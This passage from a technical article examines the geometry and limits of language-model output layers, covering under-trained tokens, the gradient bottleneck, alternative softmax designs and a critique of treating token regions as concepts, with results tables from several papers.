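Training can also move E's vector. Each time E is the correct token, training adds a multiple of the current hidden state to W_E, which pushes the vector further in that direction. A common token gets many of these updates, while a rare one may get too few to move past its neighbours. Grivas and colleagues found that their search generally took more steps for rare tokens, which fits this explanation. However, as the previous section showed, a token losing at its own vector is only a rough warning sign, because whether it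 loses there depends on where the origin is.

### Under-trained tokens

Some tokens are never the correct answer during training. Developers often build the tokenizer from different text than they use to train the model, so its vocabulary can include strings that the model rarely or never sees. Training still changes the unembedding vectors of these tokens. At each step, the update to token i's vector is proportional to

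(y_i − p_i)h

where y_i is 1 if token i is correct and 0 otherwise. For a token that is never correct, this is always −p_ih, so every step moves the vector away from the current hidden state.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains that unused tokens therefore end up with vectors in a similar direction, which lets the model give them all very negative logits. The updates can even give an unused token a region if they push its vector out to a corner of the hull, but that region would lie in a direction that the network's usual hidden states avoid. Two unused tokens that start with identical vectors also receive identical updates, so they remain duplicates. This may explain some of the duplicates Pappalardo found in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

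Land and Bartolo used this shared direction to find under-trained tokens. For models with one matrix for input and output, they ranked tokens by how closely their vectors matched the direction of known unused tokens' vectors. For models with separate matrices, they looked for short input vectors, since a common training method shrinks the vectors of tokens that never appear. They then tested the most suspicious 2 per cent with repetitive prompts that lead a model to repeat an ordinary token with high probability. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1 per cent in every prompt.

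| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Tokens below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |

Under-trained tokens typically made up between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the vocabulary. Their number depended heavily on how well the tokenizer's training text matched the model's. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has three times as many under-trained tokens as GPT-2 XL. One of them is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which wasn't among the confirmed cases in GPT-2. GPT-NeoX has very few, and its developers used the same text collection for the tokenizer and the model. Gemma 2B and 7B have the same vocabulary size but very different numbers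 of under-trained tokens, so vocabulary size alone doesn't determine how many there are.

For the open model OLMo v1.7, Land and Bartolo could compare these results with the training text, and their indicators closely tracked how often each token had appeared in it. They also ran the prompt test on 49,575 tokens and found 191 under-trained ones. Testing only the top 2 per cent had already found 175 of these.

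A probability below 1 per cent in these prompts doesn't show why a token fails. Its region could be empty, or the network may never have learned to reach it. The link with training frequency makes the second explanation more likely for most of these tokens. Land and Bartolo use "unreachable" in a different sense, for tokens that the tokenizer never produces from text, and they left such tokens out of the prompt test.

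The network doesn't predict some tokens because it learned not to in training. In the model Jamba, the marker for the start of a text clearly appeared in training, yet its highest probability in the prompts was about one in 100 million. This is the right behaviour, since such a marker normally appears only in the input. Failures matter more when a user asks for the token. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o couldn't correctly repeat many such strings, and sometimes couldn't distinguish the original from their own wrong answer.

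### How the learning signal reaches the network

Even when a token appears often enough, the network has to learn from its mistakes through the output layer. The gradient of the loss shows how each number in the model should change to reduce the loss. For the logits, it has V entries, p_i − y_i for each token. The output layer then passes the rest of the network only d numbers:

Σ_i (p_i − y_i)W_i

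Godey and Artzi call this the gradient bottleneck. In the toy model at (1, 1), if D is the correct token, the gradient for the logits of A, B, C and D is (0.63, 0.23, 0.004, −0.86), but only (0.59, 0.45) reaches the network.

The four-number gradient is the sum of two parts at right angles to each other. The first is a change in the logits that some movement of the hidden state could produce, and only this part affects what the network receives. The output layer removes the second. The whole gradient has length 1.09, the surviving part 0.28 (26 per cent of the whole) and the removed part 1.05 (97 per cent). The percentages add up to more than 100 because lengths at right angles combine by Pythagoras' theorem.

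Godey and Artzi measured the same quantity on 10,000 web documents for GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models. The removed part was 95 to 99 per cent as long as the full gradient, so the surviving part was about 14 to 31 per cent as long. This agrees with the cosines between the full gradient and the surviving part, which were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. Murugan's critical reply, *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026), gives the surviving length as 1 to 5 per cent, which would be true only if the lengths of the two parts added up to that of the full gradient.

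How much is lost depends mainly on the ratio of d to V. According to *Copy-Paste Language Models*, a later paper by Godey and Artzi, trained output layers remove about as much as random matrices of the same shape. A random matrix keeps about √(d/V) of the original length, or roughly 10 per cent for Gemma 4 E4B's dimensions.

These figures don't show how much useful information is missing. A hidden state with d coordinates can move in only d independent directions, so it couldn't follow the full gradient even if it received it. The removed part still trains the output layer, because each token's entry in the gradient updates that token's vector. When Murugan excluded the removed part from that update in a small model, the loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89.

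### Slower learning with a narrow output layer

To measure the effect on training, Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens of web text. All had the same six-layer network with 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 49,152. They differed only in the output layer, which was built from two smaller matrices that capped its rank at a value from 32 to 4,096. The table gives average scores on six standard tests at the end of training.

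| Rank of output layer | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| 32 | 42.0 |
| 128 | 46.3 |
| 512 | 49.2 |
| 1,024 | 50.4 |
| 4,096 | 50.8 |

The model with rank 4,096 matched the final loss of the model with rank 32 after 700 million tokens, so it trained about 16 times as fast. But no modern language model has only 32 dimensions. Most of the improvement in test scores came below rank 1,024, although the loss kept improving up to 4,096.

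This experiment doesn't separate learning from expressiveness. An output layer of rank 32 compresses the gradient and also limits which probability distributions the model can express. Either effect could raise the loss. Even a narrow layer can give the most likely token its correct probability, but the loss also depends on the other tokens.

Murugan tried to separate the two effects. In one version of a small model, the output layer computed its logits and updated its own weights as usual, but sent the network a gradient of lower rank. In another, the output layer itself had the lower rank, as in Godey and Artzi's experiment. The table shows how much each change raised the loss, averaged over five runs.

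| Model | Rank kept | Lower-rank gradient only | Lower-rank output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bytes, d = 32 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| Single bytes, d = 32 | 8 | 0.080 | 0.183 |
| Single bytes, d = 32 | 4 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| Larger tokens, d = 96 | 48 | 0.059 | 0.180 |

Restricting only the gradient did between a third and two-thirds as much harm as restricting the whole layer. The compressed learning signal therefore probably contributed to the slowdown that Godey and Artzi observed, but we can't attribute the whole 16-fold difference to it. The evidence is limited because Murugan's largest model had 2.26 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Godey and Artzi's. Murugan also removed part of the signal that normally reaches the network, so we can't tell from this how much the network would gain from the part that never reaches it.

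Murugan also increased the number of output tokens in a model from 256 to 4,096 by adding tokens that were never the correct next token. The loss barely changed. This is weak evidence against the bottleneck, because a model quickly learns to give such tokens almost no probability. The gradient entries for these tokens are then close to zero, so the output layer has little extra signal to lose.

### A language of repeated symbols

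Godey and Artzi also designed a task where expressiveness shouldn't matter. In their artificial language, SpamLang, each text consists of one randomly chosen symbol repeated 64 times, so the model only has to repeat the previous symbol. Since two dimensions are enough to give every token a region, 576 should be plenty. They trained a transformer with 106 million parameters, not counting its token vectors, on 41 million tokens and varied the vocabulary from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols.

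The task became harder as the vocabulary grew. With 16,384 symbols, the model repeated its starting symbol correctly in a sample. With 131,072, it soon switched to wrong symbols, and none of the learning rates that Godey and Artzi tried worked well. This is better evidence of a learning problem than the experiment with the 2-billion-parameter models, because weights that solve the task exist at every vocabulary size.

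However, a larger vocabulary also left the model with fewer examples of each symbol. Godey and Artzi counted about 300 occurrences per symbol at the largest size. Murugan notes that these came from only about 4.9 separate texts, since each text repeats one symbol 64 times. A simpler model that had to learn a fixed partner for each symbol reached 100 per cent accuracy with 128 separate one-symbol texts per symbol, but 26.6 per cent with two texts of 64 repetitions each, although the number of training positions was the same.

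This explanation may not fully explain the result. Murugan's model had to memorise each pair separately, while SpamLang has one rule for all symbols. A transformer that uses the same matrix for input and output could solve SpamLang by passing each symbol's vector through almost unchanged, even for symbols it has rarely seen. Godey and Artzi tried both shared and separate matrices and found little difference, so a lack of examples doesn't obviously explain the failure with a shared matrix. However, neither study varied the number of separate texts in the original transformer task.

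*Copy-Paste Language Models* tested a possible remedy, a second output path that lets the model copy a token from earlier in the text. With a vocabulary of 512,000 symbols, an ordinary model reached 34 per cent accuracy on SpamLang, while models with the copying path solved the task at every vocabulary size. This result alone is weak evidence about gradients, because SpamLang requires the model to copy an earlier token, which the added path does directly.

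Two other tests are more informative. When Godey and Artzi kept the copying path but stopped its gradient from reaching the rest of the network, most of the path's benefit disappeared. The path also gave no benefit in models that read single bytes, whose vocabulary of 257 is smaller than d, so the output layer is not a bottleneck. Both results fit the idea that the path helps by carrying more of the learning signal. But stopping the gradient also keeps the network from learning hidden states useful for copying, so the first test doesn't completely isolate the effect of the bottleneck.

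## Output layers designed to remove the limits

An ordinary output layer has three limits. Tokens can have empty regions, the matrix of log-probabilities has a low rank, and most of the gradient never reaches the rest of the network. Researchers have designed several alternatives, but most remove only one or two of these limits. The table compares the alternatives for layers without biases.

| Design | Empty regions | Low rank | Lost gradient |
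|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-length vectors | Removed, except for duplicates | Remains | Remains |
| Mixture of softmaxes | Remain | Removed | Remains |
| One increasing function for all logits | Remain | Removed | Remains |
| Lookup of similar contexts | Removed for tokens in the stored text | Removed | Remains |
| Several codes per token | Can still occur | Relaxed | Not tested |
| Copying from earlier text | Removed for tokens already in the text | Relaxed | Reduced |

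### Equal-length vectors

When all unembedding vectors have the same length, every token has a region unless its vector exactly duplicates another's. In the toy model, stretching D's vector from (0.5, 0) to the length of A's makes it (2, 0), the same as A's, so the two tokens tie everywhere. Rescaling therefore helps a token only if its vector points in a different direction from every other token's. If we also turn D's vector by 20 degrees and shorten B's and C's to length 2, D wins in a wedge 58 degrees wide.

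The rank limit remains, because the four tokens still share two dimensions. The tokens now come in the order A, D, B, C around the circle, so the line from A to B crosses the line from D to C. As a result, A and B can't take the top two places together, and neither can C and D, although every pair could in the original toy model.

One extra dimension can make all the vectors equally long without changing any existing prediction. If R is the length of the longest vector, we give each token the extra coordinate √(R² − |W_i|²). In the toy model, this is 1 for A, 0 for B and C, and 2.18 for D. When the hidden state's third coordinate is zero, the logits are the same as before. At (0, 0, 1), the logits equal the extra coordinates, so D has the highest. A and D also no longer coincide, because the extra coordinate turns their difference in length into a difference in direction.

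Empty regions are therefore easy to remove in theory, but the network still has to learn to use the new direction. The resulting regions can also be nearly useless. If two vectors of length one are a degree apart, a hidden state of length 100 that points straight at one of them gives it a logit only 0.015 higher than the other's.

### Mixtures of softmaxes

The mixture that Yang and colleagues proposed computes K hidden states for each context, applies softmax to each, and averages the results:

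p_i = Σ_k π_k · exp(W_i·h_k) / Σ_j exp(W_j·h_k)

The network computes both the hidden states h_k and the weights π_k, which sum to one. All K softmaxes use the same unembedding vectors.

A mixture of two softmaxes can produce the distribution (0.45, 0.10, 0.45), which the one-dimensional layer with token vectors −1, 0 and 1 could not. At h = 2.185 the probabilities are 0.011, 0.10 and 0.889, and at h = −2.185 they are the same in reverse order. Averaging the two gives the required distribution. The rank limit no longer applies because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is not a linear function of the hidden states.

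The mixture also no longer divides a single space of hidden states into a power diagram. The next table shows the toy model with two equally weighted softmaxes, at the hidden states (0.4, 0.55) and (−0.75, −0.03).

| Token | First softmax | Second softmax | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| D | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

B has the highest overall probability, although the first hidden state lies in A's region and the second in C's. D still can't rank first, because averaging doesn't make that possible for tokens inside the hull.

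Yang and colleagues tested whether the higher rank mattered by training a control that averages the hidden states before a single softmax. The control has the same added components as the mixture, but its rank stays at the number of dimensions, 280. On the Penn Treebank, test perplexity was 58.95 for an ordinary layer, 57.55 for the control and 55.97 for the mixture, so nearly half of the gain came without an increase in rank. On WikiText-2, the control did slightly worse than the ordinary layer (65.98 against 65.40), but the mixture reached 63.33.

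The results for different numbers of softmaxes are also mixed. With three, the rank was already 6,467, but perplexity was only 0.3 points lower than the ordinary layer's. With 15, the rank was 9,981 and perplexity was another 2.7 points lower. Perplexity fell most on the much larger One Billion Word dataset, where seven softmaxes reduced it from 42.77 to 37.10 with slightly fewer parameters.

The mixture needs more computation because each softmax has its own logit for every token. Training usually took two to three times as long. In one case it took 6.4 times as long, because the mixture used so much memory that the team had to split its batches. In Gemma 4 E4B, 15 softmaxes would raise the output layer's work from 671 million multiplications per token to about 10 billion.

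### One increasing function for all logits

A cheaper way to raise the rank is to replace the exponential in softmax. Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues (2018), in *Sigsoftmax*, multiply it by the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)):

p_i = exp(z_i)σ(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)σ(z_j)

The logarithm of the sigsoftmax numerator is 2z − ln(1 + exp(z)). This is close to z for high logits and to 2z for very low ones, so the log-probabilities are no longer linear in the logits. In the one-dimensional layer, softmax fixes the ratio of p₁·p₃ to p₂² at 1, but with sigsoftmax the ratio falls from 1 at h = 0 to 0.42 at h = 2.

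The model still cannot produce the probabilities (0.45, 0.10, 0.45). The new numerator rises whenever the logit rises, so a token with a higher logit has a higher probability. The middle token's logit is always halfway between the other two, so its probability can never be below both of theirs.

The same holds for any increasing function f, because f(z_i) is greater than f(z_j) exactly when z_i is greater than z_j. Every ranking and every region stays the same, including the empty regions. If the vectors of "king", "woman", "queen" and "man" form an exact parallelogram, "king" and "woman" still can't both be more likely than "queen" and "man". The argument also applies when the model learns f, as in a 2019 method by Octavian Ganea and colleagues that *Copy-Paste Language Models* groups with sigsoftmax. Only a function that differs between tokens could change which token is most likely, and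 the simplest example is an output bias.

Kanai and colleagues tested several functions on recurrent networks with 400 dimensions. Ordinary softmax gave a rank of 402 on both text collections. The table shows the results for the alternatives, with perplexity on test text.

| Output function | Rank, Penn Treebank | Perplexity | Rank, WikiText-2 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid alone | 1,304 | 48.9 | 463 | 43.5 |
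| Sigsoftmax | 4,640 | 49.2 | 5,465 | 42.9 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 9,980 | 48.0 | 12,093 | 40.8 |
| Mixture of sigsoftmaxes | 9,986 | 47.7 | 19,834 | 40.3 |

Sigsoftmax beat ordinary softmax on both the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, without extra parameters. But higher rank did not reliably mean better predictions. The sigmoid alone had less than a third of sigsoftmax's rank, yet it predicted the Penn Treebank slightly better. A function based on ReLU reached a rank of 31,400 on WikiText-2, but training was so unstable that its perplexity was above 20,000.

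Kanai and colleagues also prove that sigsoftmax can match any distribution that softmax produces, at least in the limit, if the layer can raise all its logits together. When all logits are very high, every sigmoid is close to 1, which leaves only the exponentials, as in softmax. They treat this condition as equivalent to being able to give all tokens equal probability. The toy model is a counterexample, since it gives equal probabilities at the origin but can't raise the logits of A, B and C together. Adding one learned number inside the sigmoid solves the problem, though Kanai and colleagues left it out of their experiments.

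The curve that limits Gemma 4's logits is another such function, so it can raise the rank but can't give a region to a token that has none.

### Looking up similar contexts

A nearest-neighbour language model keeps a record of its training text. For each position, it stores a vector that represents the context, together with the token that came next. To make a prediction, it finds the stored vectors closest to the current one, gives closer neighbours more weight, and adds up the weights for each token. It then mixes this distribution with the network's own:

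p_i = (1 − λ) · p_i(network) + λ · p_i(neighbours)

The lookup can make a token inside the hull the most probable. At the toy model's hidden state (0.231, 0), the network gives A a probability of 0.37 and D a probability of 0.26. If D followed all the stored neighbours and λ is 0.27, D's probability rises to 0.46 and A's falls to 0.27. With this λ, however, the lookup can move a token into first place only if the network's most probable token leads it by less than 0.37.

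Xu and colleagues used almost exactly this λ, and the lookup lowered their model's perplexity from 21.75 to 19.17. None of the model's tokens were inside the hull, so promoting such tokens couldn't explain the gain. Xu and colleagues traced much of it to the stored vectors, which came from a slightly earlier point in the network than the usual hidden state. A second, ordinary output matrix applied to this earlier vector achieved about 55 per cent of the gain without the lookup.

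Approximate search also gave a lower perplexity (19.17) than exact distances and exact neighbours (19.74), perhaps because approximation reduces overfitting to the stored text. The temperature of the neighbours' distribution affected the results too.

More expressive output layers improved predictions much less. Xu and colleagues gave each token up to nine trained vectors, which would let its region consist of several separate pieces, but this did not consistently improve on using one. Without any lookup, fine-tuning a mixture of softmaxes on top of the trained network lowered perplexity only to 21.32 at best. The full record kept improving predictions as it grew, but it held about 150 million vectors and took up roughly 300 gigabytes.

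### Guaranteed sets of labels

The 2023 output layer of Grivas, Vergari and Lopez, mentioned in an earlier section, can produce every set of up to k labels. Each label has an angle t on a circle, and for k = 2 its vector is

(1, cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t)

Suppose six labels are 60 degrees apart and the classifier should output only those at 0 and 180 degrees. The hidden state (−0.2, 0, 0, 0.5, 0) gives a label at angle t the score −0.2 + 0.5 cos 2t. The score is 0.3 for those two labels and −0.45 for the other four, so only those two are positive.

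The guarantee becomes fragile as the labels get closer together. With 10,000 evenly spaced labels, the three-dimensional version (k = 1) can select a single label using a direction of length one only if the threshold falls within a range about 0.0000002 wide. The layer also guarantees only which labels score above zero, so it doesn't remove the limit on their probabilities.

### Several codes per token

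*MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026) replaces each token's single unembedding vector with a sequence of four codes. Each code comes from a different hash function, which turns any input into a fixed but random-looking number, here one of 16,384 values. Many tokens share each code, but the program ensures that no two share all four.

The output layer predicts the four codes one after another, updating its hidden state after each. A token's probability is proportional to the product of its codes' probabilities, so its score is a sum of four dot products. This sum equals one dot product between a joined hidden state and a joined token vector, each four times as long as usual. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the rank limit rises from about 2,048 to 8,192.

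The joined space still has a power diagram, so tokens can in principle have empty regions. But a token has a nonempty region if each of its codes can have the highest probability in its own softmax, because we can choose the four parts of the joined state separately. The network computes all four parts from one hidden state, so they can't vary as freely.

At 1 billion parameters, the model beat an ordinary one on eight of ten tests. The ordinary model had two extra layers so that both had the same number of parameters. On LAMBADA, the new model scored 35.3 per cent against 30.7. At 3 billion parameters, the gap on LAMBADA widened to 37.3 per cent against 28.6, but the ordinary model did worse than its smaller counterpart, so a weak baseline may explain part of the difference.

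Xue and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the higher rank limit, but they didn't measure the rank. The results for their smallest models don't fit this explanation well. A bottleneck should limit the 100-million-parameter model most, because it has only 768 dimensions, yet an ordinary model with four extra layers beat the hashed one on seven of ten tests. The researchers trained each configuration only once.

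The design also makes it easier to add tokens to the vocabulary. Xue and colleagues added about 15,000 tokens for Arabic, Chinese and Hindi by assigning them unused combinations of codes. An ordinary model needed 31 million new parameters for the same tokens.

### Copying from earlier text

The copying path described in the previous section scores earlier positions in the text instead of vocabulary entries. It adds up the scores of all positions that hold the same token, then mixes the resulting distribution with the ordinary one. A gate sets the weight of the copied distribution, and a learned option lets the model use its ordinary prediction if nothing in the text is worth copying.

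Copying can also make D the most probable token. At (0.231, 0), if D occurs earlier in the text and copying puts its entire weight of 0.2 on D, then D's probability is 0.41 and A's is 0.30. Copying doesn't help predict a token that hasn't yet appeared. But *Copy-Paste Language Models* found that about 60 per cent of the tokens in a large collection of web text had already occurred within the preceding 4,000 or so tokens.

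The path scores only the positions in the text so far, which are usually far fewer than the tokens in the vocabulary. Early in a text, the part of the gradient it removes can be as short as 15 per cent of the whole, compared with over 99 per cent in the ordinary layer.

At 1.7 billion parameters, the copying models reached the ordinary models' final loss 1.25 times as fast, or twice as fast when most of the network had access to only the last 256 tokens. Average accuracy on seven standard tests rose by 0.4 to 0.9 points. Predictions improved even where the model copied almost nothing, as we would expect if the extra gradient trained the whole network better.

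Godey and Artzi also adapted a 2023 design by Haw-Shiuan Chang and colleagues that scores tokens from the context with separate hidden states, which was intended to make the layer more expressive. In models with 135 million parameters, the adapted design lowered perplexity from 16.34 to 16.19, while the copying path lowered it to 15.85. The 2023 design was originally added to models that had already been trained, so this test may not show it at its best.

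### Why the linear layer remains standard

The plain layer needs only one matrix multiplication, and its limits rarely seem to cause serious errors. Exact searches have found empty regions in very few models, and the rank limit mainly affects unlikely tokens. Developers therefore have little reason to use a mixture of softmaxes, which multiplies the computation in a layer that already requires a lot of it.

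Making the whole network wider can also relax the rank limit. Yang and colleagues rejected this in 2017 because going beyond several hundred dimensions didn't improve the models of the time, which easily overfitted their small training sets. Current models have thousands of dimensions and far more training text. The strongest results for mixtures of softmaxes and sigsoftmax come from networks with 280 to 900 dimensions, so they don't show how much a current model would gain from either method.

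Some gains also shrink as models improve. Xu and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour lookup lowered perplexity by 2.29 points in the smallest GPT-2, but by only 0.80 in a version with 774 million parameters.

Slower training is a weaker argument against the copying path, which added about 3 per cent to training time at 1.7 billion parameters and less than 1 per cent in timing tests of networks with 9 and 30 billion. Those larger networks were untrained, so the tests measured only speed and memory. The evidence that the path improves predictions extends only to 1.7 billion parameters.

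## Do the regions represent concepts?

Ma and Wolfinger propose that each region of the power diagram is a concept. On this view, the concept "dog" is the set of hidden states for which the token " dog" has the highest logit, and a category such as "pet" is the union of its members' regions. They also argue that the diagram's weights encode which concepts include others. If so, one could read a hierarchy of concepts from the output layer's parameters without running the model.

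Most earlier work treats a concept as a direction. For example, a common way to make a model's answers more honest is to add a vector to its internal states that points from "deception" to "honesty". Other researchers represent a concept as a single point, such as a token's unembedding vector, or as a cluster of internal states. Clusters have no exact edges, whereas a region's borders are determined by which token the model predicts. Ma and Wolfinger see this exactness as the main advantage of their definition.

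### Separating animals from plants

Ma and Wolfinger reason that a good definition of concepts should make it easy to separate two categories with a hyperplane. They prove a theorem about when a hyperplane separates two unions of regions, but their experiment represents each token by a single point, not a region, and trains a linear classifier on those points.

In the toy model, suppose A belongs to one category, and B and C to another. The line x = 0 separates A's vector from the other two, but no line separates A's region from theirs, because B wins at (1, 2), C wins at (1, −2), and A wins halfway between them, at (1, 0).

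The theorem also requires a gap of some width between the two categories. In a layer without biases, every non-empty region is a cone with its tip at the origin, so all categories come arbitrarily close together there. Many current models have no output biases, so the theorem's conditions can never hold for them unless one of the categories is empty.

Ma and Wolfinger took words from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and kept those that are single tokens. For Microsoft's Phi-2, this left 93 words for animals, 48 for plants, 498 for kinds of cognition and 1,302 for kinds of event. To compare animals with plants, they drew 40 words from each category, trained the classifier on 60 per cent of them and tested it on the rest. They repeated this 500 times. The table gives the average error rates for their representation, for whitened unembedding vectors (rescaled so that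 the vocabulary varies equally in every direction) and for final hidden states.

| Model | Categories | Whitened vectors | Hidden states | Ma and Wolfinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Animal, plant | 0.121 | 0.145 | 0.111 |
| Phi-2 | Event, cognition | 0.213 | 0.192 | 0.180 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Animal, plant | 0.087 | 0.148 | 0.108 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Event, cognition | 0.218 | 0.226 | 0.206 |
| Pythia-70M | Animal, plant | 0.167 | 0.196 | 0.179 |
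| Pythia-70M | Event, cognition | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.193 |
| Gemma-3-270M | Animal, plant | 0.101 | 0.120 | 0.128 |
| Gemma-3-270M | Event, cognition | 0.237 | 0.242 | 0.198 |

When Ma and Wolfinger mixed the two categories at random, all the error rates rose to about 0.5. Their representation did best in all four comparisons of events with cognition, but whitened vectors beat it on animals and plants in three of the four models.

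Its lead on animals and plants in Phi-2 was only 0.01, or about a third of a word out of the 32 tested in each run. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.05. Averaging 500 runs makes the means more precise, but all the runs drew on the same 141 words.

There is also a problem with what the classifier received. Ma and Wolfinger represent a region by its site c, which is half the unembedding vector, together with an extra coordinate |c|² − ν, where ν is the site's weight. In their version of the diagram, ν = b + |W|²/4, so the extra coordinate is

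|W|²/4 − (b + |W|²/4) = −b

Without biases, this is zero for every token, and the classifier receives only a rescaled unembedding vector. The Gemma and Pythia models have no output biases, so in six of the eight comparisons the classifier gets no information about regions beyond the vectors themselves. Phi-2 has biases, but they add only one number to the 2,560 the classifier already has. The experiment therefore gives little support to Ma and Wolfinger's conclusion that the weights improve separation.

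The different results for ordinary and whitened vectors probably come from how the classifier was trained. Whitening is normally a reversible linear transformation, so any hyperplane that separates the two categories in the ordinary vectors corresponds to one that separates them in the whitened vectors, and vice versa. With only 48 training words in 2,560 dimensions, many hyperplanes separate the categories perfectly, and the error on new words depends on which one training produces.

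### The domination score

Ma and Wolfinger's evidence for a hierarchy rests on a "domination score". For tokens j and k, it is

Domination(j → k) = ν_j − ν_k − |c_j − c_k|²

Their theorem states that if this score is positive, k's region lies inside j's, as the concept "dog" might lie inside "animal". But regions never overlap, because only one token can have the strictly highest logit at a given hidden state. Therefore, only an empty region can lie inside another.

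Substituting the formulas for the sites and weights shows what the score actually measures:

Domination(j → k) = b_j − b_k + (W_j·W_k − |W_k|²)/2

The score is j's logit minus k's logit at the hidden state W_k/2, which is k's site, so a positive score means that j beats k there. In their proof, Ma and Wolfinger check this point and then wrongly extend the result to all of k's region. In a layer without biases, the score is positive exactly when k loses to j at k's own vector. An earlier section described such a loss as only a rough warning sign that a token is hard to predict.

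A vocabulary containing only A and D disproves the theorem. The score from A to D is (1 − 0.25)/2 = 0.375, so A dominates D. But D wins in half of the plane, as an earlier section showed.

The score also changes when we add the same vector to every unembedding vector, although this changes no prediction.

| Added vector | A | D | Score from A to D | Score from D to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.375 | −1.5 |
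| (−2, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1.5, 0) | −1.125 | 0 |
| (−3, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−2.5, 0) | −1.875 | 0.75 |

A dominates D in the first row and D dominates A in the last, but each token's region and probabilities are the same in every row.

Without biases, the direction of the supposed hierarchy depends only on the lengths of the vectors. The dot product W_j·W_k is the same in both directions, so the score from j to k exceeds the score from k to j by (|W_j|² − |W_k|²)/2, which is positive whenever W_j is the longer vector.

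The lengths of the unembedding vectors may still be informative, because training settles on one particular set of vectors. At each step of plain gradient descent, the updates to these vectors add up to zero, because the predicted and target probabilities each sum to one. If the model has a separate input matrix, the average unembedding vector therefore stays where it started, so the origin isn't entirely arbitrary. But rare words often have short vectors, as Demeter and colleagues observed, so " animal" could dominate " gazelle" simply because it is more common.

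### Testing the hierarchy

In their experiments, Ma and Wolfinger compare each domination score with a background level. To decide whether "animal" includes "dog", they subtract the average score from "animal" to a random set of tokens, and count a positive result as a yes. In a layer without biases, the answer is yes if

W_animal·(W_dog − W̄) > |W_dog|² − (average of |W|²)

where W̄ and the average on the right are taken over the random tokens. So "dog" needs an above-average dot product with "animal", and the longer its vector, the larger that dot product must be. The result still depends on the position of the origin. With B and C as the background tokens, the adjusted score from A to D is 3.875, but adding (6, 0) to every vector changes it to −0.625.

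Ma and Wolfinger tested the score on the four WordNet categories. The table shows its accuracy in per cent, with their random baseline in brackets.

| Model | Animal | Plant | Event | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 73 (51) | 88 (52) | 72 (52) | 59 (51) |
| Pythia-70M | 92 (54) | 90 (54) | 56 (54) | 45 (54) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57 (58) | 61 (58) | 75 (57) | 65 (58) |
| Gemma-3-270M | 96 (48) | 95 (46) | 98 (47) | 95 (46) |

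Most results are well above the baseline, but those for cognition in Pythia-70M and animals in Gemma-2-2B are below it. The smallest Gemma model did far better than the larger one, which is hard to explain if the score measures how well a model has organised its concepts.

All the words tested under a category were true members of it, so a method that always answered yes would have scored 100 per cent. A stricter test would include non-members, such as "rose" under "animal", and reversed pairs, such as "animal" under "dog". It would also need to compare words of similar frequency, to rule out the explanation based on vector length.

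The rival method did little better than chance, but Ma and Wolfinger could not test it in its original form because it relies on a list of attributes, such as "can fly" and "has fur", that was not public. They used the main directions of variation among the word vectors instead, and acknowledge that this may explain the poor results.

One of their examples suggests that the score picks up general association. For " Dogs" in Phi-2, it correctly listed "puppy" as a narrower term, but also "furry" and "barking", which are not kinds of dog.

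The experiments show that unembedding vectors contain information about meaning. A linear classifier can distinguish animals from plants with an error of roughly 10 to 20 per cent, and the name of a category often has an unusually high dot product with the names of its members. These findings about the vectors are useful, but they don't depend on treating regions as concepts.

### The Geometric Lens

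Ma and Wolfinger also use regions to interpret the vectors in a network's earlier layers. Their method, the Geometric Lens, runs a vector through the remaining layers while blocking information from other tokens. It then labels the vector according to the region where it ends up.

They tried the lens on prompts that contain a distraction, such as a fictional world in which Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, followed by "The Louvre Museum is located in the city of". The models usually answered with one of the two swapped cities, but at layer 20 of Phi-2 the lens gave the correct city in 56 per cent of the prompts about Paris, 31 per cent of those about London and 49 per cent of those about Berlin. An older method, Patchscopes, gave it in 55, 25 and 13 per cent. Across four models, the lens did at least as well as the two alternatives in every test.

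This suggests that the lens can recover information that doesn't reach the final answer. Ma and Wolfinger go further and call the lens's label the true meaning of the vector, but the label is only what the network would predict if it stopped using the context at that point. They also chose layer 20 after noticing that Phi-2 tended to produce correct facts around there. The lens would work equally well if the final regions represented only next tokens.

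### Tokens and meanings

The most direct objection to the theory is that each region belongs to a token, and tokens don't correspond neatly to meanings. The words " big" and " large" have separate regions although they mean nearly the same thing. So do " Paris" and "Paris", which differ only by a space. Many other tokens are word fragments with no meaning of their own, and a concept whose name takes several tokens has no region. This is one reason Ma and Wolfinger had only 93 animals to test in Phi-2.

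For the prompt "The capital of France is", the Geometric Lens gave "Paris" in some of Phi-2's middle layers and " Paris", with a leading space, at the end. Ma and Wolfinger suggest that the model first finds the right fact and then the right form of the word. This is plausible, but it treats the two regions as having the same meaning.

They could reply that a union of regions can represent such a meaning, just as it represents a category. The theory would then allow one concept for both forms of "Paris" and another for all synonyms of "big". But the power diagram doesn't determine which regions to combine. In the experiments, that information came from WordNet.

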